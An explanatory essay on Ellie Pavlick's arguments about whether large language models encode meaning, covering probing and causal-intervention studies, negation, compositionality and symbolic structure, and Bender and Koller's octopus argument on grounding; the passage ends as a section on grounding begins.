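# Ellie Pavlick on symbols, grounding and meaning in large language models

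## Why does Pavlick look inside language models before judging them?

A large language model is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. Their fluency has revived an old dispute in linguistics, philosophy and cognitive science about what meaning is and what it takes to have it. Many researchers doubt that text prediction can lead to anything like human understanding, while others suspect that the models may help explain how human understanding works.

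Ellie Pavlick is a computer scientist at Brown University, where she leads the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab, and a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds language models. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *AI human understanding and values* (2025), she is also the first director of ARIA, a national institute that develops trustworthy AI assistants.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that nobody can yet rule these systems out as models of how people represent meaning. That is a weaker claim than saying they encode meaning, and much weaker than saying they represent it as people do. She collects evidence for the stronger claims, and says she is defending what she takes to be the minority opinion among researchers close to the subject, but she concludes only that the debate is still "anybody's game".

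### From text to representations

Nearly all computer models of word meaning rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning shows in the contexts where it occurs, which the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put forward in the 1950s. The simplest method is to count how often each word in a vocabulary of V words appears within two words of "cat" in a large body of text. The V counts give "cat" a position in a space of V dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts have positions near one another, so "cat" ends up closer to "kitten" than to "mortgage", even though no one gave the computer a definition of "cat".

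Language models learn by prediction instead. Given the words w₀ to wₜ₋₁, the network outputs a probability for every possible next word, P(wₜ | w₀, …, wₜ₋₁). Training compares this output with the word that actually came next, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make that word more probable, and repeats this across the whole body of text. BERT, a 2018 model used in most of the early experiments, learned by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, as in "The ___ purred loudly".

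Between input and output, the network turns each word into a pattern of numbers, called its representation. Older systems gave "bank" one fixed pattern. BERT and its successors compute a new one for every sentence, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money can have different patterns. In *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, a review written for linguists, Pavlick (2021) points out that this reverses the older approach. Earlier researchers started from word meanings and looked for ways to combine them into sentences, whereas the newer networks learn to process whole sentences and pick up whatever they encode about single words in the process. After reviewing the evidence, Pavlick judges that these representations capture word meaning and knowledge of the world fairly well, but capture the way meanings combine much less well. She also urges linguists to treat the representations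 as theories worth testing.

### The question and its limits

Pavlick asks which representations and processes explain human language competence, and whether a trained model could serve as an account of them. She limits these questions to meaning because few people now dispute that language models are good at predicting language, and a growing number accept them as models of grammar.

She also limits the comparison to adults. A language model learns by repeatedly reading internet text and guessing each word in turn, and Pavlick says flatly that children do not learn this way. She proposes that a trained model might still resemble an adult speaker, even though the two learned differently. This avoids a comparison with how children learn, which the models would lose. The drawback is that she accepts that what people represent is closely linked to how they came to represent it. She sets learning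 aside mainly because AI research had not yet produced relevant experiments.

Pavlick answers two objections. The first is that neural networks lack symbolic structure, meaning discrete, reusable units that general rules can combine. In a system with such structure, "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" use the same parts. The second is that models trained only on text lack grounding, the connection of words to perception, action, goals or social life. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller concluded in 2020 that such training cannot teach meaning, even in principle. Critics usually support both objections with tests that the models fail, and Pavlick first asks what those failures show.

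### Performance and competence

Performance is how well a system does on a given task, while competence is what its internal structure equips it to do. The two often differ in people. A tired speaker may garble a sentence she could otherwise say properly, and a student who has memorised the answer key can get full marks in algebra without knowing how to solve the problems.

Pavlick argues that researchers have to compare representations and processes, because her question is about them. Test scores are at best indirect evidence, since they depend both on what a system represents and on how it turns those representations into an answer. A system can score well for the wrong reason. In 2019, Pavlick, Tom McCoy and Tal Linzen showed that BERT-based models for judging whether one sentence follows from another relied on superficial cues, such as how many words the sentences share. A system can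 also score badly despite having the right representation, if a later step spoils the result. Researchers therefore have to examine a model's internals to find out what it represents. Until they understand those internals, they can't claim either that the model's processing resembles a person's or that it doesn't.

Some of the tests that critics use can make people, too, look as if they don't understand "not". Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took her test sentences from experiments on people, including a 1983 study of the N400, an electrical brain response that reflects how well a word fits its context. After "A robin is not a", people's N400 responses indicated that "bird" fit and "tree" didn't. Psychologists conclude that this measure, taken 400 milliseconds into a word, misses an understanding of "not" that people show when they have time to think.

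The example also suggests that Pavlick slightly overstates her point when she writes that behavioural successes and failures "tell us little". Psychologists have learned a great deal about human language from behaviour, by designing tests in which rival explanations predict different results. We learn little from raw scores, but a carefully controlled comparison can be quite informative, even if several mechanisms could still explain the result.

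One objection to Pavlick's approach is that we credit other people with understanding based on what they say and do, without examining their neurons. Pavlick agrees that she is setting a higher bar for models and says that this is the point. A scientist who proposes a network as a model of the mind is offering an explanation, and a black box that predicts well explains very little. An I-know-it-when-I-see-it standard may be enough to decide whether a colleague has understood an email, but it doesn't explain how understanding works. Her reply is convincing for the question she asks, but much less so for someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot understands a request and sees no reason to hold it to a standard that people don't have to meet.

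### The robin that is not a bird

Ettinger gave BERT 72 simple sentences with the last word missing and compared the probabilities it assigned to a true and a false ending. For sentences like "A robin is a ___", BERT ranked "bird" above "tree" every time. It did the same for sentences like "A robin is not a ___", so it never ranked the true ending higher when the sentence was negated.

On Pavlick's reading, BERT does represent the link between robins and birds, and this failure comes from what it does with that link. She divides a language model's work into two subprocesses: converting text into representations, and converting representations into behaviour. Training rewards a network for predicting words, not for saying true things, so it could encode the right relation and still produce nonsense whenever nonsense looks more like its training text. The failure counts against BERT as a complete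 model of meaning, but it doesn't show that BERT has the concepts wrong.

The example doesn't fit her division neatly, because working out what "not a bird" means is arguably part of representing the sentence, not a later step of acting on it. The result most directly supports a distinction Pavlick also uses, between knowing how words relate and combining them. However, on a handful of more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the larger version of BERT preferred the true ending in every negative case. Ettinger suspected that such statements were more common in the training text.

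More recently, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, they gave six openly available models 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without. The models chose the right one of two answers for 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet adding "not" shifted the probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time. The researchers then disabled attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, in the later layers. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. The models had represented the negation internally, but later layers partly overrode it with simple word associations. This is close to what Pavlick guessed about BERT, although about a third of the answers were still wrong after the change.

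### What the early models got right and wrong

The rest of the evidence in the 2021 review comes mostly from models released between 2018 and 2021, which are tiny by later standards. The numbers are best read as a record of what those models could do.

Several teams found that BERT's word representations matched human judgements of similarity better than the older fixed ones. They also handled ambiguity plausibly, placing the two senses of "bank" further apart than the related senses of "chicken" (the animal and the meat). BERT showed some sensitivity to who does what to whom. Ettinger compared the probability it gave to "served" after "which customer the waitress had" and after "which waitress the customer had". The larger BERT gave the sensible version a higher probability in 86% of such items, but by a margin of at least 0.01 in only 43%. BERT's top guess matched people's favourite completion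 in only about 14% of cases.

*What do you mean, BERT?* (Mickus, Paperno and colleagues, 2019) reports the most awkward finding on word meaning. If representations capture meaning, the occurrences of one word should be close together. For each occurrence, the researchers measured its distance *a* from the average position of its own word and its distance *b* from the nearest average of any other word, then computed (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). About 26% of occurrences had a negative score, which means they were closer to another word's average than to their own word's. Words with several meanings account for part of this, but BERT had also been trained on pairs of sentences, with a numerical tag marking which sentence each word belonged to, and traces of the tag remained in the final representations. Still, when the researchers averaged the occurrences of each word, the averages correlated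 with human similarity ratings at 0.705, against 0.669 for word2vec, an older system.

Pavlick considers the results on word meaning more positive than negative. BERT sometimes draws finer distinctions than a dictionary does, and she says nobody can yet tell whether this is a flaw or a discovery about human word meanings. A discovery is plausible for "arms", which formed separate clusters for being swept up in someone's arms and for arms in handcuffs, because people may well store something of that difference. This is much harder to defend when BERT's representation of a word shifts because the word is in the second sentence of a pair.

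Her verdict on world knowledge is also mostly positive, and here the evidence is more uneven:

- Probing classifiers, small models that learn to read a chosen property from a network's representations, identified less obvious properties of objects, such as that zebras stand upright, with a median accuracy of around 80% for BERT. That was nearly twice the figure for older representations.
- On linking objects to their attributes (apples are edible), BERT often came within ten points of human performance. It did worse on linking objects directly to what one can do with them.
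- Asked for facts such as Dante's birthplace, models did about as well as the best databases that software had built automatically from text. This was a low standard, since the top answer was often right less than 20% of the time.
- Small changes to a prompt could undo a right answer. A model might name the capital of Rhode Island when asked one way and not another, and the stray word "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___" was enough to turn "fly" into "talk".
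- Numbers went badly. Representations separated three from a thousand but not three from four.

Answers that change with the wording of the prompt are a bigger problem for Pavlick than plain mistakes. If a model's reply depends mostly on that wording, as one 2021 study she cites concluded, even its correct answers are poor evidence that it has encoded the facts.

### Looking for concepts

Researchers who look for meaning inside a network need some idea of what would count as finding it. In *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, a 2024 interview in Quanta Magazine, Pavlick says that her group decided early on that "meaning involves concepts in some way". On this view, meaning apple by the word "apple" requires a concept of an apple, which exists whether or not one is talking about apples. She calls this a theoretical commitment that not everyone makes. Someone who thinks that meaning lies in what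 speakers do to listeners, for instance, will not accept that finding a concept amounts to finding meaning.

Pavlick wants something she can "grab within the neural network" that plays a causal role in what the model does. A probing classifier can't establish that causal role alone. If a probe can determine from the representation of "man" whether the man saw the elephant or the elephant saw him, the representation probably contains that information, though probes are prone to false positives. Even then, the model may not use it.

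Researchers can go further with a causal intervention, in which they change the representation and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Pavlick's example in the interview is a single vector, a list of numbers, that seems to stand for retrieving a capital city. Her group found that adding this vector while the model processes a question about France produces "Paris", and adding it for Poland produces "Warsaw". This is a real finding because the network could have memorised each pair separately instead of using a shared, reusable component. Pavlick readily acknowledges that the finding is also very simple. In the same interview, she warns against over-claiming, says that the way current models solve problems is less intelligent than it seems, and argues that having a precise account to test matters more than whether one calls the result "meaning".

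### Can the argument lose?

A reader might suspect that no result could count against the models if every failure on a task is dismissed as mere performance and every failure to find a representation is blamed on immature tools.

Pavlick's 2023 paper gives some grounds for the worry. She admits that researchers had little evidence of logical inference or variable binding (attaching an item to a slot in a rule) inside networks, but adds that it was too early to treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. She does name a result that would have defeated her case, saying that a failure to find any representation of grammatical or semantic roles "would be a non-starter". She doesn't say how long researchers must search before finding nothing counts against her case, though she expects the next decade of work to change the picture significantly.

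Inspection has revealed weaknesses in language models as well as strengths. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compares sentence representations in models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Sentences that assign the same roles should have more similar representations than sentences with the roles reversed, but only a minority of cases showed that pattern. Human similarity ratings followed the roles more closely. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes a brain-imaging study with a similar result for pairs like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Both findings suggest that role information shapes the models' representations differently from ours, though neither means that the information is missing from the models. Pavlick says critics should bring this sort of evidence.

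Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, criticise the mechanism itself. They put questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" to eight recent models. When a model had answered the plain version of a question correctly, it repeated that answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In the open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident of the original answer. Inside four of these models, the researchers found components that suppress the original answer, such as "Madrid", and others that promote a favourite substitute, such as "Paris". According to the accounts the researchers cite, people use the original answer to work out what to exclude, whereas in the models a strong original answer mostly interferes.

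### Standards for a model of the mind

By 2026 much of Pavlick's premise had become ordinary methodological advice. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) ask when a match between the behaviour of people and a large pretrained network justifies treating the network as an explanation of cognition. They agree with her that a match alone is never enough, and they set out four stages of work. Researchers first adapt a human experiment into an equivalent task for the model. They then state a linking hypothesis, which specifies which feature of the model corresponds to which human measure. For example, a word's improbability might correspond to reading time, or the distance between representations to judged similarity. Next they compare the model with people, especially in conditions where rival theories make different predictions. Finally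 they compare different models, or damaged versions of one model, to find which features the match depends on.

Shah and colleagues are stricter than Pavlick in one respect. They treat a close behavioural fit as necessary, though not sufficient, so a network with well-organised concepts would still fail if it didn't behave like a human. Pavlick's 2021 review is closer to this view than her 2023 paper seems to be. She writes in the review that as long as nobody can explain how representations turn into behaviour, these systems remain language processors and not models of semantics.

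The demand for a linking hypothesis also applies to evidence from inside the network, where the choice of layer or distance measure can change the answer. The two 2026 studies of negation show how much a conclusion can depend on that hypothesis. Both examined Llama 3.1-8B, among other models. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly construct a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid", and noted that a line of neuroscience research describes people as doing the same. Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the negated concept and favour a substitute, and concluded that models differ from people. The studies used different prompts and methods, but they also compared the models with different theories of how people understand "not", and psychologists have not settled which theory is right.

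## Can a neural network learn symbols?

The best-known argument that neural networks can't explain thought comes from a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who understands "Jo loves Sam" also understands "Sam loves Jo", a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They explained it by saying that the two sentences consist of the same parts, so a mind that can build one can build the other.

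Pavlick explains that this requires a model to use the same representations of "Jo", "loves" and "Sam" in both sentences, the same representations of the two roles (the person who loves and the person who is loved), and the same rule for combining them. A traditional symbolic program works this way by design. A neural network could instead learn an unrelated pattern for each sentence, in which case it might understand one but not the other.

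### How early models handled combinations

In her 2021 review, Pavlick usually gives the evidence in the models' favour first. She reverses the order for systematicity because most researchers agreed that the models didn't have it. In one experiment she describes, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network to turn commands such as "turn left then jump twice" into sequences of actions. It handled new commands that only recombined familiar pieces, but failed badly when the sequences were much longer than any in its training. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen had networks translate sentences into logical formulas. The networks did poorly with familiar words in new roles, for example when "cat" had always named the one acting and now named the one acted on.

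Larger pretrained models also had trouble with short phrases. Their similarity scores for pairs like "average person" and "ordinary citizen" barely correlated with human ratings once researchers controlled for shared words.

Other failures were milder. One test used invented words in questions such as whether "all blickets dax" rules out "some blickets don't dax". Accuracy fell from the 90s for familiar words to the 80s for invented ones. Many of the worst results also came from small networks trained only on one artificial task, and people are themselves sometimes unsystematic in judging what follows from a sentence. Pavlick concluded that the models were not compositional enough, but that they "do not fail spectacularly enough to close the book".

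She also found that researchers disagreed about what they were testing. Fodor and Pylyshyn define compositionality by how representations are built. Many experiments that cite them measure only a model's answers, and other researchers define compositionality by people's intuitions about how words combine. A model can meet one definition and fail another, for the same reason that competence and performance can differ.

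### Whether networks learn what they could implement

By 2023 Pavlick had replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument by suggesting that a neural network might develop symbolic parts within its ordinary connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves said that a network can implement a symbolic system, and nobody disputes this. Researchers disagree about whether a network will learn to do so from a simple training task, with no symbolic machinery built in. Many doubt it and build hybrids, in which a conventional program handles the logic and a network handles the rest.

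Pavlick considers it a distraction, for now, to ask whether the symbols a neural network learns would be real or only imitations. The question matters only if real symbols and their neural imitations predict different things about people, and in that case experiments can decide it.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) had already tried to test this question in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, where they took several requirements from Fodor's later theory of concepts and wrote a test for each. They invented 18 categories of image, with names like "dax" and "blick", and used 1,000 training images for each. Each category combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy). They tested five image-processing networks, three of them pretrained on other images. The only labels in the naming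 task were the category names, so a network had to form any representation of "oval" on its own.

The networks passed the test for reuse. A probing classifier trained to detect a shape in some categories also detected it in categories it had not been trained on, so the network represented the shape in the same way across them. The networks also passed the test for modularity, because the other features were still readable after the researchers erased one feature from a representation. They failed the causal test, which required that erasing a shape that "dax" depends on should reduce the network's naming of daxes to chance and leave unrelated naming unaffected. Lovering and Pavlick suspected that their tools were partly responsible, because the erasing method removed only information that a linear classifier could read, and they report results after only its first step.

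In her 2023 paper, Pavlick reports the reuse and modularity found in this experiment but not the failed causal test. The omission is significant because she argues in the same paper that representations without a causal role may be irrelevant to what a network does.

Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge another limit of the design. A "dax" is anything with a certain layout, shape and stroke, in no particular order, so nothing in the task corresponds to swapping Jo and Sam. The experiment therefore shows reusable parts but doesn't address the harder half of the 1988 challenge. It also didn't test whether the networks behave like humans. When 150 people tried the naming task, their majority answer was right only 63% of the time, mostly because they had trouble seeing fuzzy edges, whereas the networks could tell the edges apart well.

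### Evidence that networks use these representations

Causal interventions are stronger evidence than probes, which can find information that a network never uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares this to a climate simulation, where a classifier could find jet streams in the numbers even if no variable in the program stands for one.

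Their clearest example of an intervention involves a network that learned Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers could use probes to read the state of every square from the network's representations. When they changed the represented colour of a disc, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Pavlick cites similar results for language. Researchers have edited a model's internal state so that it treats a noun as a verb. Others changed a model's record of Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and its predictions about his professional achievements changed to match. Pavlick, Michael Lepori and Thomas Serre located subnetworks, small sets of connections within a larger network, that encode a single concept. These concepts included whether one object is inside another, in image models, and whether a noun is singular, in language models.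 Switching these subnetworks on and off often had the intended effect. Pavlick says that each such study deserves scrutiny because the methods are so new.

Pavlick attributes the lack of evidence on logical inference and variable binding partly to the available methods, because techniques for finding concepts don't easily extend to finding the functions that operate on them. She still thinks some mechanism for variable binding must exist, because language models write grammatical sentences with structures that never occurred in their training text. Here she infers internal competence from good behaviour, a kind of argument she warns others against.

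### What the mind computes and how it does so

In 2023 Pavlick assumed that explaining human thought requires symbols in some form, and asked whether neural networks could acquire them. She was later one of five equal authors of *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), which questions that assumption. The paper points out that much of the case for symbols in the mind rests on people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before, and learn from a few examples. Neural networks now do these things too. An image generator can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, and about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. If a network can do all this without built-in symbols, the same abilities in people are weak evidence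 that people use symbols.

The paper still gives symbols a role, using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr proposed that we can explain a system at three levels, and addition is an easy way to see them:

- The computational level is the problem and its ideal solution. The sum of 36 and 59 is 95, however anyone works it out.
- The algorithmic level is the method. A schoolchild adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1, while someone else might add 60 to 36 and take away 1.
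- The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as neurons or a silicon chip.

Griffiths and colleagues still use symbolic systems such as grammar and logic at the computational level, to describe the problems minds must solve. They doubt that the old evidence shows that, at the algorithmic level, people solve those problems by manipulating symbols.

This departs less from Pavlick's 2023 position than it seems to, because she had left open what form the symbols take. In the earlier paper, researchers who favoured networks had to find something like human symbols inside the networks. The main change is that researchers who favour symbols now also need new evidence that people have symbols.

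The argument is weakest on where the networks got their abilities. They learned from language, mathematics and computer code, and Griffiths and colleagues concede that networks produce these human-like phenomena only after training on data from symbolic systems. The networks also need trillions of words, while a person needs an estimated 10 million to 100 million. Someone who believes that people think in symbols can argue that the networks have learned to copy the output of symbolic minds.

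Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defend the language-of-thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking operates on sentence-like mental symbols, and call it "the best game in town". In a passage that Pavlick quotes, they allow that networks might match human performance by implementing the core features of a symbolic system, including discrete parts, structures that attribute properties or relations to things, and parts that stay the same whichever role they fill. If so, a network's success with language is not evidence against symbols until someone shows that it succeeds without them. Griffiths and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that showing how networks implement symbols would be one way to restore the case for symbols at the algorithmic level.

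### Binding names to roles

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence so far that networks implement something like symbols. Thomas McCoy was also an author of the 2025 paper.

They start from the binding problem, the question of how a network records which item fills which role. Suppose a network represents Jo as (1, 0) and Sam as (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1) for both "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo", so the sum doesn't record who loves whom.

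One solution, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, is to give the roles vectors as well. Let the doer be (1, 0) and the receiver (0, 1). The network multiplies every number in a name by every number in its role, which produces a small grid, and then adds the grids for the sentence. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both, the totals are:

| | Doer in "Jo loves Sam" | Receiver in "Jo loves Sam" | Doer in "Sam loves Jo" | Receiver in "Sam loves Jo" |
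|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two grids differ, although they use the same names, roles and rule. Multiplying a grid by the doer vector recovers the doer's name. The first grid gives (1, 0), which is Jo, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Sam.

McCoy and colleagues write the general version as W(Σ f⊗r) + b, where f is a filler such as Jo, r is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described and Σ adds up the pairs. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum into a list of numbers as long as the network's own. To test a network, the researchers adjust these quantities until the formula approximates the network's representations as closely as possible. They then replace the representations with the approximations and check whether the output is still right.

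How well the formula fits depends on the choice of roles. For a small network that reversed lists of letters, it worked almost perfectly when the roles were positions counted from both ends, but poorly when positions were counted only from the left. It failed when every letter had the same role. With positions counted from both ends, average accuracy exceeded 99% in 11 of 12 combinations of task and network design, and was 97.3% in the other.

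The researchers then found that, in seven large language models, the representation of the full stop after a simple sentence such as "The photographer called the teacher" contained enough information to reconstruct the sentence, and the formula captured all of that information. They studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS more closely on six tasks covering arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. Replacing its representations of the input at every layer lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points.

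They also edited single pairs of filler and role. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the economists, not the tourists, were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model's answer changed as predicted 90.3% of the time on average. In a task with code that assigned lists to the variables x and y, changing which variable the code used worked in 96% of cases. This partly fills the gap that Pavlick admitted in 2023, although the formula describes how GPT-OSS stores such pairs, not how it computes with them.

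The network could still be storing "Jo as doer" and "Jo as receiver" as two unrelated items. To check, McCoy and colleagues left out some pairs when fitting the formula, then used it to predict them. This can work only if the network combines fillers and roles in a regular way. The formula beat the best possible guessing strategy for nearly all the networks and tasks, with arithmetic in GPT-OSS among the exceptions.

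This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but they also wanted a guarantee. The networks may have formed these representations only for combinations they had met in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest this as one reason why networks can have compositional representations and still generalise poorly to new combinations. The researchers also had to choose the candidate roles in advance.

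McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks are approximately symbolic. In one of their tests, a decoder trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle layer succeeded 71% of the time with the model's own representations and 96% of the time with the formula's cleaner versions. The model therefore seems to contain a noisy copy of a symbolic structure. This complicates the 2025 argument, which treated networks as working without symbols. If networks contain approximate symbols, their success is much weaker evidence against the idea that people have symbols too.

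### Symbolic structure and human structure

A network can have symbolic structure that differs from people's. The brain-imaging study that Dolan described tests whether the two differ. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. (Fodor here is James Fodor of the University of Melbourne, not Jerry Fodor.) The sentences came in six sets with overlapping words. One set included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

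The researchers measured how similar the brain's response was to each pair of sentences, and compared these similarities with those in several computer models. Across pairs from the same set, in the brain's language network, the correlations were:

- −0.204 for a model that averages the words and ignores their order
- −0.045 for an average of five transformers, the type of network behind modern language models
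- 0.070 for a model that sorts the words by role before comparing them

A negative correlation means that pairs the model treated as alike tended to produce less similar brain responses. The transformers did better than models that ignore word order but worse than models that keep track of roles.

These correlations are all small, and other people's ratings of how similar the sentences were barely correlated with the brain data either, which the researchers call surprising. Most of the transformers were also fairly old models for encoding sentences. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method. GPT-4 also did the sorting for the role-based model. James Fodor and colleagues therefore claim only that language models' representations aren't organised around information about roles as the brain's are, not that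 the models lack this information.

The Jo and Sam example shows how this fits with McCoy's results. Suppose a network records the words present as (10, 10) and then adds the four numbers from the grid. "Jo loves Sam" becomes (10, 10, 1, 0, 0, 1) and "Sam loves Jo" becomes (10, 10, 0, 1, 1, 0). The roles are easy to read from the last four numbers, and a suitable W makes McCoy's formula fit exactly. But the two lists have a cosine similarity of 200/202, or about 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The network's representations would therefore be nearly identical overall, even though they encode exactly who loves whom.

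McCoy's results are harder to reconcile with *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2025 study of sentence similarity. It found limited evidence of doer and receiver information in any part of four models' representations, though some parts of the attention mechanism captured it robustly. This may be partly because the two teams looked for different roles. In "The photographer called the teacher", the subject is also the doer, so a model could reconstruct the sentence from word positions alone, whereas in "The teacher was called by the photographer" the doer comes last. McCoy and colleagues found that for complex sentences the full stop mainly recorded word order, although their edits to GPT-OSS worked only when they respected grammatical structure.

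Models may also differ from people in how many methods they use at once. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 runs several calculations in parallel. One gives a total of around 92, another gives 5 as the last digit, and another gives 95 as the last two digits. Together they produce the right answer. In logic puzzles, mechanisms that respond to whether an argument's content is plausible can override one that follows its form.

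Networks do sometimes learn a general method. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, like hours on a clock. It first memorised the training examples. Later it learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation, and then discarded the memorised answers. This happened only when training penalised large connection strengths, which discouraged memorising.

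Beckmann and Queloz say that people, by contrast, can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They support this partly with Einstein's description of the aims of science. Their account fits deliberate reasoning, but they acknowledge that people also rely on shortcuts and parallel processes, and Griffiths and colleagues note that plausible content distorts people's logical judgements as well as the models'. The contrast applies less to everyday language understanding, which is what Pavlick wants to explain, because people don't look for unifying principles when they read a sentence like "Jo loves Sam".

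## Can there be meaning without intentions or contact with the world?

Even if a network represented "Jo loves Sam" with exactly the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, many critics would say that the sentence means nothing to the network, because the network has only ever received text. Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument for this in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argue that a system can't learn meaning if its training contains only the form of language, such as marks on a page or sounds.

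Pavlick left grounding out of her 2021 review, though she acknowledged the criticism and called grounding a priority for future work. In her 2023 paper, she answers Bender and Koller's general claim but doesn't repeat the thought experiment that made it famous.

### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and never sees the islands, but he is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

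This works for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but he can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that after similar messages. Then a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and O can't help her. Bender and Koller say that A would now discover the deception, if she survived. The catapult reply had seemed meaningful only because A assumed that its sender meant something by it.

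Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. For "Open the window!", i might be getting the listener to open a particular window. Understanding e means working out i. Speakers and listeners do this by relying on conventional meaning, which is what an expression means across all its uses. "It's cold in here" always describes the temperature, even when the speaker wants someone to close the door. Bender and Koller hold that conventional meaning must also connect to something outside language. O receives only the expressions, so he can't learn how they connect to intents or to anything outside language.

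They give a parallel from programming: training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever showing it what any program does, and then asking it to run one. They agree that this test is ridiculous, and say that the octopus faces the same problem.

Bender and Koller's argument combines a definition with a prediction, and the prediction has held up less well. When they asked GPT-2 about the bear and the sticks, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas current chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller argued that O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep finding new things to say. But a network that stores reusable parts, as McCoy and colleagues found, can respond to new messages without memorising them.

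A chatbot's success isn't a clear counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument, though, because the argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that further training, on reading comprehension for example, might teach some aspects of meaning, and today's chatbots get a lot of it.

Bender and Koller's definition doesn't settle the matter alone either, because text that contains no intents may still carry a great deal of information about them. A historian can often work out what a long-dead letter writer wanted. Bender and Koller would answer that the historian already knows a language and lives in the world, whereas O can't test his guesses about what A wants. The disagreement is largely about how much a learner can work out about the world when it starts with only text.

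### Symbols for thinking and symbols for talking

Pavlick replies by separating two claims that critics often merge. One is that meaning requires communicative intent. The other is that it requires some other contact with the world, such as perception, emotion, hunger or goals unrelated to communication.

The demand for communicative intent goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers mean things by using words to influence their listeners. Pavlick cites the philosopher Gilbert Harman against it. Harman distinguished between using symbols to calculate and using them to communicate. A shopkeeper adding up a column of figures is calculating, and communicates only when she tells someone the total. She could also invent a private notation for solving some kind of problem, and mean something by each symbol without planning to show it to anyone.

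Harman defended conceptual role semantics, the theory that a symbol's meaning is its role in thought and inference. For example, people who accept that Sam is Jo's uncle will infer that Sam is male and belongs to Jo's family, and such inferences help make "uncle" mean what it does. Communication may be only a small part of a word's role. Pavlick says that the broader view, which ties meaning to internal computation, is arguably dominant among linguists and cognitive scientists. If it is right, we should ask what happens between a model's input and its output, not whether the model intends to communicate.

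Harman's notation shows that people can mean something without intending to communicate it, but not that they can do so without any intention, because the shopkeeper decides what each symbol stands for and already has plenty of meaningful thoughts. Pavlick therefore needs the further claim that the right internal role is sufficient for meaning, which the example doesn't establish.

Part of the dispute is about the word "meaning". Bender and Koller call their definition a working one and say that a model like BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it. Pavlick could accept most of this as a description of the network, but she disagrees with them about whether a well-organised set of concepts counts as meaning when nobody is using it to communicate.

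### Can words get their meaning from other words?

Even if meaning doesn't require communicative intent, someone could still argue that understanding "red" requires sight and understanding "hungry" requires a body. Pavlick gives two answers, each from a different theory.

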